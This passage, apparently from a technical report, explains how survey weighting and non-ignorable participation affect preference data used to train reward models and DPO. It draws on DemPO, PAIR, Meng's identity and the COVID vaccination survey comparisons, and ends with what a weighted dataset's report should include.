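Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the loss with one that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/m^{\alpha}$ for large margins $m$. A weight then has the same effect as dividing the margin by a fixed number, which still matters when margins are large. In their image experiments, this raised test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighting the usual loss. But it suits preference data less well. The new loss is not the Bradley–Terry loss, so the gap between two scores no longer corresponds to a share of votes. And in the case they analysed, the best weights were roughly the cubes of the ordinary ones, which would turn a ratio of 6 between two groups into 216.

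### Short training runs

DPO can converge to the same solution as these classifiers. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) proved that DPO converges to the widest-margin solution, using a linear approximation of the language model and assuming that it could fit every pair. They did not study survey weights, but the argument about copies applies to their result too.

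How soon this happens matters in practice. At the first step of DPO, every margin is zero, so each comparison's pull is exactly proportional to its weight. Sasaki and Sato tracked how much each of 1,000 unweighted pairs had contributed to the training of GPT-2, a small language model. The top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total at first and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, contributions became concentrated on a small subset of pairs within three epochs. Larger models may therefore stop responding to weights much sooner than the early experiments suggest.

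Weights also help most early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network to recognise four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution, so the benefit of weighting depends on stopping before then. The rare items were labels, not groups of raters, but a reward model could well learn a majority's tastes first in the same way.

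*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that weights matter in ordinary reward-model training. The study used 155,577 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and a smaller set of expert-checked comparisons on science, mathematics and coding. Its method repeatedly trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each vote's weight would affect the model's loss on the expert set, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. On held-out expert comparisons, reweighting lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving every answer a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.693, so the model trained on unweighted votes had learned very little about this domain.

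Driss and colleagues learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused them to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single epoch. The weighted models did better than unweighted ones at every size, which shows that a large reward model responds to weights in a short run. Population weights may have a smaller effect. The method chose the learned weights because they improved the trained model, and it could vary them from vote to vote, whereas a population weight is the same for all of a rater's votes, whatever their content.

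A developer with a small representative panel could try the same method, using the panel's comparisons as the target in place of the expert set. The developer would not need any demographic data on the volunteers. In one experiment, the best results came from using only 250 target pairs to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

With ordinary population weights, it is safest to train for only one or a few epochs and to compare the weighted model's predictions with those of an unweighted model during training. If the predictions converge, the weights are no longer having an effect. Having several people judge the same pair also helps preserve the weights' effect, because no model can fit both sides of a disagreement.

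### PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They started with 3,000 tweets, each labelled by 15 people for offensive language and for hate speech, and randomly selected 12 of the labels for each tweet.

They used these labels to simulate a population with equal numbers of two types of people, A and B. If a share $p$ of the real raters had called a tweet offensive, a type A person would call it offensive with probability $p - b$ and a type B person with probability $p + b$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. They varied $b$ from 5 to 30 percentage points and built four datasets for each value.

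| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each included twice |

In the smaller unbalanced dataset, type A people supply two thirds of the labels but make up half of the population, so their weight is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. The weight for type B is 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the adjusted dataset contains every type B label twice. It has 12 labels per tweet, but by Kish's formula they carry only as much information as 8 equally weighted labels.

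Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 of the tweets for five epochs and averaged the results over five runs. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of raters who had applied the label. For offensive language, the gap grew with $b$ when the training data were unbalanced, but replication kept it close to its level with representative data at every value of $b$.

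F1, a measure of how well the model's yes-or-no decisions match the labels, hardly differed between the datasets. This is unsurprising because, even with $b$ at 30 points, the smaller unbalanced dataset lowers the average probability by only 10 points, which changes the decision only for tweets that 50% to 60% of people find offensive. The difference might never show in a content filter with a fixed threshold, but a developer training on preferences needs accurate probabilities because the second stage of training magnifies small errors in them.

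Replication did not clearly improve the results for hate speech, a label that raters had applied in only 16.7% of cases. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. The limits on the probabilities may also have distorted the calibration measure. Suppose 5% of the real raters called a tweet hateful and $b$ is 20 points. Type A people then never use the label, because their probability can't fall below zero, and type B people use it 25% of the time. The simulated population's true rate is 12.5%, but the calibration formula appears to use the original 5%. The smaller unbalanced dataset, with a rate of 8.3%, would then seem better calibrated than the representative one. This fits the results, in which the representative data had the worst calibration when $b$ was between 10 and 20 points. On tweets that divided the raters, where the limits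 don't matter, the adjusted data did about as well as the representative data and better than the unbalanced data for both hate speech and offensive language.

The simulation also makes all raters of the same type interchangeable. Eckman and colleagues deleted type B labels at random, so the remaining labels differed from those of type B people as a whole only by chance, which made participation ignorable by construction. The experiment shows that copying labels can repair a model when participation is ignorable, but not how often that is true of real volunteers. Its data also suited weighting unusually well, since each tweet had many conflicting labels that no network could fit at once.

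### DemPO's panel lottery

Sana and colleagues applied weights to real preference data in a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO). They used 57,750 pairs of answers from 1,394 PRISM raters. Their idea comes from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers often select members by lottery under quotas for age, sex and other characteristics.

They set quotas for seven characteristics of US adults: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within 10% of its target had 145 members. They then used the LEXIMIN algorithm to compute a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. LEXIMIN makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The lottery gives each rater $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of sitting on the panel.

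The single-panel model trains only on the votes of one panel drawn by lottery. The weighted model trains on all the raters' votes, with weights $w_i = \pi_i$. In DemPO, $\pi_i$ is the chance that a quota system would select rater $i$ from the people who have already joined, which is high for underrepresented groups. Inverse-probability weighting also gives these groups more weight, but it does so by dividing by a person's chance of joining the volunteer sample, which is high for overrepresented groups.

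In the invented sample, a panel of 100 that matches the population must include 40 of the 800 younger volunteers and 60 of the 200 older ones. Each younger volunteer therefore has a 5% chance of selection, and each older volunteer has a 30% chance. These chances have the same ratio as the post-stratification weights of 0.5 and 3. Weighting all 1,000 volunteers by the inverse of these chances would instead give younger people 96% of the influence.

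With several characteristics, weighting by $\pi_i$ resembles raking, because it matches each separate total but not necessarily the combinations. It matches the totals because every panel meets the quotas, so the average over panels does too. The method also limits the largest weight to about 9.6 times the average, since nobody's chance of selection can exceed 100% and the average chance is 145/1,394.

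Sana and colleagues prove that the two models have the same objective on average. Let $L_i$ be rater $i$'s average loss over their own comparisons, and let $k$ be the size of the panel $S$. The average panel loss, over all the panels that the lottery could draw, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i\, L_i$$

The right-hand side is the weighted loss, since the $\pi_i$ add up to $k$.

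### What DemPO found

The team trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO. They compared the weighted and single-panel models with an unweighted model trained on all the pairs, a model trained on PRISM's census-matched sample of 230 Americans, and the original model without preference training. They tested the models against 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 broadly representative Americans had proposed and voted on in a separate project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

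For the 8-billion-parameter models, the weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The single-panel model beat the unweighted one in 61.8%. At all three sizes, the overall order from best to worst was the single-panel model, the American-sample model, the weighted model, the unweighted model and the original model.

Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average panel loss, so selecting a panel represents the population no better, on average, than weighting does. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that it is better to start with a representative group of raters than to correct the data afterwards. The weighted model also uses the same lottery as the panel, yet it ranked below the American sample. This counts against their suggestion that the panel beat the American sample because the lottery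 protects scarce groups and treats similar people equally.

Chance is one possible explanation, because the team drew only one panel. A vote among 145 people has a margin of error of about 8 points. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, but not the variation from drawing another panel or repeating the training. The panel also was not a sample of Americans, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Treating it as representative of Americans means assuming that a British rater votes like an American of the same age, religion and education.

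The models also differed in how many times they saw their training data. Every trained model received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset, about 12 through the American sample, and about 20 through the panel's 5,737 pairs. The final ranking follows the number of passes: 20, 12, two for each model trained on the full data, and none for the original model.

The team checked one consequence of this, which is that the parameters of the single-panel and American-sample models had moved further from their starting values than those of the other two. They retrained both with fewer updates, 2,200 and 2,100, so that all four models had moved about equally far. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the single-panel model's lead over the unweighted one shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 4, so how far the parameters moved explains little of the lead. But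 the shorter runs still passed through the panel's data about 12 times and the American sample's about 7 times. A fairer test would train another model on 145 raters drawn without quotas, for the same number of updates. If that model did as well as the single-panel model, representativeness could not be the reason for the lead.

The weighted model's smaller lead over the baseline, 52.0%, could have come from either of two differences between the models. The weighted model corrects the demographic mix, and it also gives raters with the same selection probability equal total weight, regardless of how many comparisons they made. Sana and colleagues describe dividing by $N_i$ only for the weighted and single-panel models. They describe the baseline as DPO on all PRISM pairs, without weights, so it apparently lets raters with more comparisons count for more.

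Other features of the experiment could affect a lead this small. GPT-5.2 chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, so a model whose answers were longer in about three quarters of comparisons could reach 52% through length alone. Normalising within batches of about 32 comparisons would instead shrink the lead, because it makes the weighted model slightly more like the unweighted one. An unweighted run that also divides by $N_i$ would show how much of the lead comes from the demographic weights.

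## Volunteers who differ from non-volunteers in the same group

Post-stratification, raking, inverse-probability weighting and MRP all assume ignorable participation, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, participation is unrelated to preferences. If volunteers prefer different answers from others in their group, an analyst can match the population on every recorded characteristic and still get the wrong result.

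### The bias that remains

Let $P_s$ be stratum $s$'s share of the population, $v_s$ the share of its volunteers who prefer answer A, and $m_s$ the share of all its members who do. The post-stratified figure is $\sum_s P_s v_s$ and the true figure is $\sum_s P_s m_s$, so the remaining bias is

$$\sum_s P_s\,(v_s - m_s)$$

In the invented sample, 70% of the younger volunteers and 40% of the older ones prefer A. The table shows two possibilities for the population they come from.

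| True support, under 35 | True support, 35 or over | True share for A | Error of the raw 64% | Error of the weighted 52% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 25% | 41% | 23 points too high | 11 points too high |
| 70% | 75% | 73% | 9 points too low | 21 points too low |

In the first case, the remaining bias is 0.40 × 5 + 0.60 × 15 = 11 points. Weighting still helps because it removes 12 of the 23 points of error. In the second case, weighting increases the error. The site attracted too many younger people, which raised A's share by 12 points, but its older volunteers liked A much less than other older people did, which lowered it by 21. These errors partly cancelled until weighting removed the first. In this sample, weighting on age increases the error whenever the remaining bias is more than 6 points in the opposite direction to the age bias.

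A modest difference in willingness to take part can produce a large bias. Suppose that people in a stratum who prefer A are $k$ times as likely to volunteer as those who prefer B. Then

$$\frac{v_s}{1-v_s} = k \times \frac{m_s}{1-m_s}$$

In the first case, $k$ is 2 among older people and about 1.3 among younger people. This could easily happen if A is the more technical answer and the site appeals to people who like technical detail. The second case is less likely, because older people who prefer B would have to be 4.5 times as likely to volunteer as those who prefer A.

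Recruiting more volunteers would not reduce this bias, nor would it have corrected the raw figure. In the first case, with the starting model and penalty from the first worked example, a model trained on the true preferences would give A 14% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on the weighted votes.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted sample. Let $R_i = 1$ if person $i$ takes part and 0 if not, let $y_i = 1$ if that person prefers A and 0 if not, and let $f$ be the share of the population that takes part. The sample average equals the population average of $R_i y_i$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true average gives

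$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{y}_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, y)}{f}$$

The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ between taking part and the preference, multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_y$$

The formula is pure algebra and holds for any sample, provided that the recorded answers are accurate.

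Suppose the 1,000 volunteers come from a population of a million adults, and the true share for A is 41%. The last two factors are then 31.6 and 0.49, so a correlation of only 0.015 produces the raw error of 23 points. A random sample would also have some correlation by chance, typically of size $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a population of $N$ people, or 0.001 here. For a fixed number of volunteers and a fixed correlation, the error grows with the square root of the population, whereas under random sampling the population's size hardly matters.

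Meng also uses the identity to calculate how many randomly chosen people would give the same typical error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

For the unweighted volunteers, the answer is about 5.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. If half of all eligible voters supported Trump and 1% of voters answered, this correlation would mean that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. One percent of eligible voters is about 2.3 million people, but by the formula their answers would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. The estimate of Trump's support would be about 2.5 points too low, even though the nominal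 margin of error would be below 0.1 points. *Modern Polling*, a book chapter on polling error, explains that demographic adjustments do not fix this problem if support for a candidate itself affects willingness to respond.

*Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (Meng, 2022) also applies the identity to weighted data. The correlation is then between the preference and each person's weight, which is zero for everyone who did not take part, and Kish's effective sample size replaces the number of volunteers. In the example, weighting on age reduces the correlation from 0.015 to 0.005 but also reduces the effective sample size to 500, which raises the second factor from 31.6 to 44.7. The error therefore falls by only about half, from 23 points to 11, although the correlation falls by two thirds. By this measure, the weighted volunteers give an estimate about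 as accurate as a random sample of 20 people would. Kish's figure of 500 is much larger because it does not account for bias.

An analyst can't calculate the correlation from volunteer data alone, because that requires the true answer.

### Three surveys of vaccination

Vaccination against COVID-19 was a rare case in which researchers knew the true answer, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

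| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 per round |
| Recruitment | Invitations to random Facebook users | Texts and emails to random households | Panel recruited by post from random addresses |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, urban or rural area, income and, in some rounds, party |
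| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The CDC's figures may have been incomplete. If they were off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's error could have been from 14 to 20 points and Household Pulse's from 11 to 17. Axios–Ipsos's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. By Meng's measure, a week of Delphi–Facebook responses in April was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

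Delphi–Facebook's weights left out education and race. Even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, and less educated people were less likely to have been vaccinated. Applying the vaccination rates that Household Pulse found at each level of education to Delphi–Facebook's respondents suggests that the skew in education accounted for only about 3 of the 11 points of error in late March.

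Household Pulse is clearer evidence that weighting can leave large errors. Its weights corrected for both education and race and were very uneven, with a design effect of 4.4 to 4.8, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for Axios–Ipsos. It still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. The people who answered must have differed from others of the same age, sex, race and education, or answered inaccurately.

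Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, to imitate Delphi–Facebook's weights. Its overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, so better weights explain little of its advantage over Delphi–Facebook. They concluded that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting. Axios–Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who lacked them, although these people made up only about 1% of the sample. Small surveys can still be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked missed the CDC's figure.

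### The reply from Delphi–Facebook's researchers

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Delphi–Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the paper. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), they accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination but argued that this was the wrong test. They had designed the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, and needed a large sample to cover individual counties.

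One test measured how well the survey ranked the 50 states by vaccination rate. In late March 2021, when the ranking was near its least accurate, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By the summer, the random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people. For estimating the national vaccination rate, however, the survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

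They also showed that the error could grow even if each person's likelihood of responding stayed the same. In their example, the population has two equal groups, and people in the first are four times as likely to respond as people in the second. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have had a vaccine, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When the group rates reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and Meng's correlation also rises.

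This weakens the case that the data were getting worse. But the example also shows that a constant pattern of participation can distort a trend, because the survey reports a rise of 54 points when the true rise is 45. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated the speed of vaccination.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's other main objection concerns measurement error. If a frightening interviewer made everyone in a random sample claim to be vaccinated, Meng's formula would give a large correlation even though the selection was sound. The three surveys also worded their questions differently. The two large ones asked whether the respondent had had a vaccine, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether the respondent knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option. People embarrassed to admit they were unvaccinated may have found the second question easier to answer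 honestly. Nobody had tested both wordings on the same people, so it is unclear how much of the gap the difference in wording explains. Bradley and colleagues accept that their measure combines selection with measurement error.

Later work partly supports the reply. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that Delphi–Facebook's typical error was 12.8 percentage points for the US vaccination rate but 0.7 points for its weekly change. By Meng's measure, a week's responses were as accurate as a random sample of about 15 people for the rate and 10,000 for the change. The survey also estimated the gap between men and women much more accurately than the overall rate, though it understated the gap. An error of 0.7 points a week is still substantial, because it adds up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks they studied.

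These results suggest that preference data from volunteers is more useful for tracking changes in a model's popularity from one version to the next than for measuring how popular any one version is. Tracking works only if the same kinds of people keep volunteering.

### A small random sample

The most direct test is to put some of the same comparisons to a random sample of the target population, which can be much smaller than the volunteer dataset. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, notes that random sampling within groups makes participation ignorable. In the first case above, where the true share for A is 41%, a random sample of 400 people would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 5 points. Allowing for chance variation in both samples, the analyst could detect any gap larger than about 6.5 points, so the 11-point gap would be clear. With only 100 people,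 it would be barely detectable.

A sample of 400 would include about 160 younger and 240 older people, enough to show roughly where the problem is. The 15-point gap among older people would exceed its margin of error of about 9 points, but the 5-point gap among younger people would fall within its margin of about 8.

If the two samples disagree, the random sample should count for far more than its size suggests. The weighted volunteers in the example are about as informative as 20 randomly sampled people, so the 400 people in the random sample should get about 95% of the weight in an average. The volunteers remain useful for the thousands of prompts that the random sample never judges. A developer could draw prompts at random from the full dataset, have each person in the random sample judge ten of them, and estimate the typical gap between the two samples for each topic. The developer could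 then subtract that gap from the volunteers' results on other prompts. This assumes that the gap is similar within a topic, which the developer can check by holding back some of the prompts that both samples judged.

The random sample should judge the same answers as the volunteers, with the same layout and instructions. Otherwise, a gap between the two groups could come from the voting procedure rather than from who voted, as Reinhart and Tibshirani argue for the vaccination surveys.

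Many people decline surveys, so non-response can bias a random sample too. Yang and colleagues compared two surveys of vaccination in India. The first, run online through Facebook, overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points. The second, a telephone survey that started from a random sample, had about a tenth as many people and still overestimated it by 16 points. A developer should therefore spend money on contacting a few hundred people repeatedly and paying them to respond before adding more people to the sample.

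### Late contributors and known benchmarks

An easier test is to compare people who volunteered readily with those who needed reminders. If reluctant volunteers resemble people who never take part, a difference between ready and reluctant volunteers suggests that volunteers also differ from non-volunteers. Suppose 120 of the 200 older volunteers voted after the first invitation and 80 voted only after reminders, and that 53 of the first group (44%) and 27 of the second (34%) preferred A. This suggests that support for A is even lower among older people who never voted.

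The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the analyst should average over many prompts before drawing a conclusion. The analyst should also compare people of the same age, because late volunteers may simply be older. Finding no difference is only weak reassurance, since even the most reluctant volunteer eventually took part. An open website has no list of people to remind, but the analyst can compare visitors who arrived on their own with those who came through advertisements or a library.

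The analyst can also ask volunteers a question whose true answer for the population is known. If a good national survey finds that 15% of adults pay for an AI service, but 30% of the volunteers do even after weighting, the weights have not corrected for some difference that probably affects preferences too. In Pew's tests on 24 such benchmarks, most of the bias remained after weighting.

A benchmark works as a test only if the weighting did not use it. Since June 2021, for example, the AP–NORC panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count, which makes its error on that question zero by design. Accuracy on one benchmark also does not guarantee accuracy on other questions. As Bradley and colleagues point out, a sample that fails on one variable is not representative, so anyone who uses it for another question needs a separate reason to trust the result.

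### How large a gap would change the conclusion

Without an outside check, an analyst can assume different gaps between volunteers and non-volunteers and see when the conclusion changes. The table shows results for different values of $k$, where people who prefer A are $k$ times as likely to volunteer as people of the same age who prefer B.

| $k$ in both age groups | Population share for A |
| --- | --- |
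| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 1 (ignorable participation) | 52% |
| 1.1 | 49.8% |
| 1.5 | 43% |
| 2 | 37% |

A loses its majority once $k$ exceeds about 1.09. The narrow win therefore depends on the two camps being almost equally willing to take part, which nobody could assume with confidence. If 80% of each age group had preferred A, A would have kept its majority until $k$ reached 4.

Martinez, West and Andridge, in the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* (2026), review a more formal method that uses the recorded characteristics to suggest how large the hidden bias might be. The method first combines those characteristics into a single prediction $X$ of each person's preference $Y$. It then assumes that the chance of taking part depends on

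$$(1-\phi)X + \phi Y$$

after rescaling $X$ to have the same spread as $Y$. If $\phi = 0$, participation is ignorable. If $\phi = 1$, it depends only on the preference itself. The data contain no information about $\phi$, so the analyst tries the whole range.

Let $d$ be the difference between the volunteers' average prediction and the population's, in standard deviations, and let $r$ be the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ among the volunteers. For an outcome measured on a scale, the bias of the raw average, in standard deviations, is

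$$\frac{\phi + (1-\phi)r}{\phi r + (1-\phi)} \times d$$

This equals $rd$ when $\phi$ is 0, $d$ when it is 0.5 and $d/r$ when it is 1. The range is therefore very wide when the prediction is weak. Martinez and colleagues recommend a correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4.

When age is the only variable used, the correlation in the invented sample is only 0.25. A version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes puts the population share for A at about 52% when $\phi$ is 0, 30% when it is 0.5 and 12% when it is 1. This range includes 41%, the first of the two possible truths, but not 73%, the second. The method assumes that hidden selection pushes the result in the same direction as the recorded selection. Because the site attracted too many young people, who tend to like A, the method allows only for volunteers liking A more than non-volunteers of the same age do. The simple table of $k$ values covers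 both directions.

The method's results on real surveys are fairly encouraging when the predictions are good. Using characteristics such as party and ideology in polls before the 2020 US presidential election, it produced estimates of Trump's support that were consistently higher than those from standard weighting and in many cases closer to the official result. Demographics predict AI preferences much less well, so the range for a preference dataset would usually be wider.

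Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) take a similar approach to trained models in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*. They calculate how large a model's average loss could be in the target population when only some of the causes of selection are fully known there. They weight the training data on the known causes, then assume the least favourable values of the others. For a reward model, the population's ages might be fully known, while only the average and spread might be available for its frequency of AI use. The bound requires the volunteer data to include every cause of selection, so it doesn't cover people who take part because of the preference itself. Liu and colleagues tested the method on medical data and not on preferences.

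### Models of non-ignorable participation

Some models are designed to estimate the hidden bias instead of using an assumed value. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) uses a randomised response instrument, which affects whether people take part but not what they prefer. For example, pollsters in Wisconsin offered a randomly chosen group of adults $30 to respond.

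Suppose a developer invites a panel to judge two answers, A and B, and offers payment to a random half of its members. Of the full panel, 25% prefer A.

| | Take part, among those who prefer A | Take part, among those who prefer B | Take part overall | Share for A among participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payment | 60% | 33% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Payment | 82% | 60% | 65% | 31% |

The developer sees only the last two columns. The two halves are random, so if participation were ignorable, the share for A should be about the same in both. Instead it falls as more people take part, which suggests that the keenest participants like A more than the others do. Bailey's model assumes that the payment multiplies everyone's odds of taking part by the same factor, here 3. Under this assumption, only the correct population share, 25%, fits all four observed figures.

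The assumption fails if the payment appeals more to one side than the other. Bailey's example is an incentive that attracts only supporters of President Biden. The model could then wrongly raise the original survey's estimate of Biden's support, giving a less accurate result than ordinary weighting. A developer should therefore offer cash, because free credits for an AI service would appeal most to people who already like AI.

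This version of the model also works poorly when very few people take part. Suppose the participation rates are 0.2% for those who prefer A and 0.1% for those who prefer B, and a payment triples both. The share for A among participants is then 40% in both halves, although the true share is 25%. The experiment doesn't reveal this bias because the payment leaves the mix of participants unchanged. The method therefore suits a panel with a high response rate better than an open website.

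In a 2019 survey of American adults, Bailey's estimate of Trump's support in the Midwest was 10 points higher than the conventionally weighted one. Bailey's model also suggested that the weighted sample overstated turnout, which fits what other surveys have found. But Bailey had no true figure for Trump's support in 2019 to check the estimate against, and acknowledges that the two methods could differ either because participation was not ignorable or because the instrument violated the model's assumption. Bailey therefore recommends such models as diagnostic tools, not as proof.

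### Wu and Zhang

In January 2026, Wu and Li-Chun Zhang debated in *The Survey Statistician* whether samples without known chances of selection are the future of surveys. Wu argued that such samples are an indispensable part of that future. They do not provide better data, but no real survey is a perfect random sample either, because some people don't respond. In Wu's view, the most important requirement is reliable information about the target population, which a few high-quality random surveys can provide.

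Zhang replied that this information does not solve the main problem. Some countries have registers that record every resident's age, sex and education. An analyst there could use the register instead of the reference sample and still not know whether volunteers differ from other people with the same characteristics. Zhang also cited a 2017 comparison in which even random surveys with low response rates were less at risk of bias than well-designed volunteer samples. Zhang's preferred safeguard is audit sampling, which checks the results against a random sample.

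The invented sample supports Zhang on this point, since the weighted figure was 11 points off even though the analyst knew the exact age distribution. But Zhang and Wu disagree less than the debate suggests. In *Author's response to comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (Wu, 2022), Wu accepted that valid results under non-ignorable participation require either a validation sample or extra assumptions, such as a response instrument. Wu also agreed in principle with the statistician Sharon Lohr's suggestion to test the assumptions with a small random sample, but noted that methods based on existing data would be more appealing in practice.

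A developer could also use the reference survey as an audit by adding a few questions that ask respondents to compare AI answers. This would probably cost much less than running a second survey.

### What a weighted preference dataset should report

A margin of error based only on the number of raters can be badly misleading. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, criticise pollsters for reporting only sampling error and propose a total margin of error that also allows for non-response. If 0.1% of adults take part in a volunteer site and everyone else could have any preference, the possible range for A runs from almost 0% to almost 100%, which is too wide to be useful. A developer can instead state the largest gap they consider plausible between volunteers and the population, and add it to the usual margin. With a maximum gap of 5 points, the invented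 sample's margin would rise from 4.3 points to 9.3.

The report should also give readers enough detail to judge that assumption and try others. For the invented sample, a short version could look like this, assuming the developer has done the random-sample check.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Target population | All adults in the country, 40% of them under 35, with the source and year of that figure |
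| Raters | 1,000 visitors to a public website, one comparison each |
| Weights | Age only: 0.5 for people under 35, 3 for others |
| Share for A | 64% unweighted, 52% weighted |
| Precision | Effective sample size 500, margin of error 4.3 points |
| Differences left uncorrected | 70% have a degree after weighting, compared with 35% of the population |
| People with no chance of taking part | The 10% of adults who never go online |
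| Validation | 41% for A among 400 randomly chosen adults, margin of error 5 points |
| Sensitivity | A loses its majority if people who prefer A are 9% more likely to volunteer than people of the same age who prefer B |

The 41% from the random sample is the better estimate of the public's view, so the developer should not present 52% as that view. The gap between the two is also a reason to distrust the volunteers' results on similar prompts.

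For a larger dataset, the developer should also report how the site chose the prompts and pairs, how many comparisons each rater made, whether the developer trimmed any weights, and how results differ by topic. It should release the individual comparisons with anonymous rater identifiers and categories for age, education and AI use, so that other researchers can compute weights for a different population. The categories have to be broad enough that nobody can recognise a rater, especially in small groups such as the 50 older volunteers without a degree.
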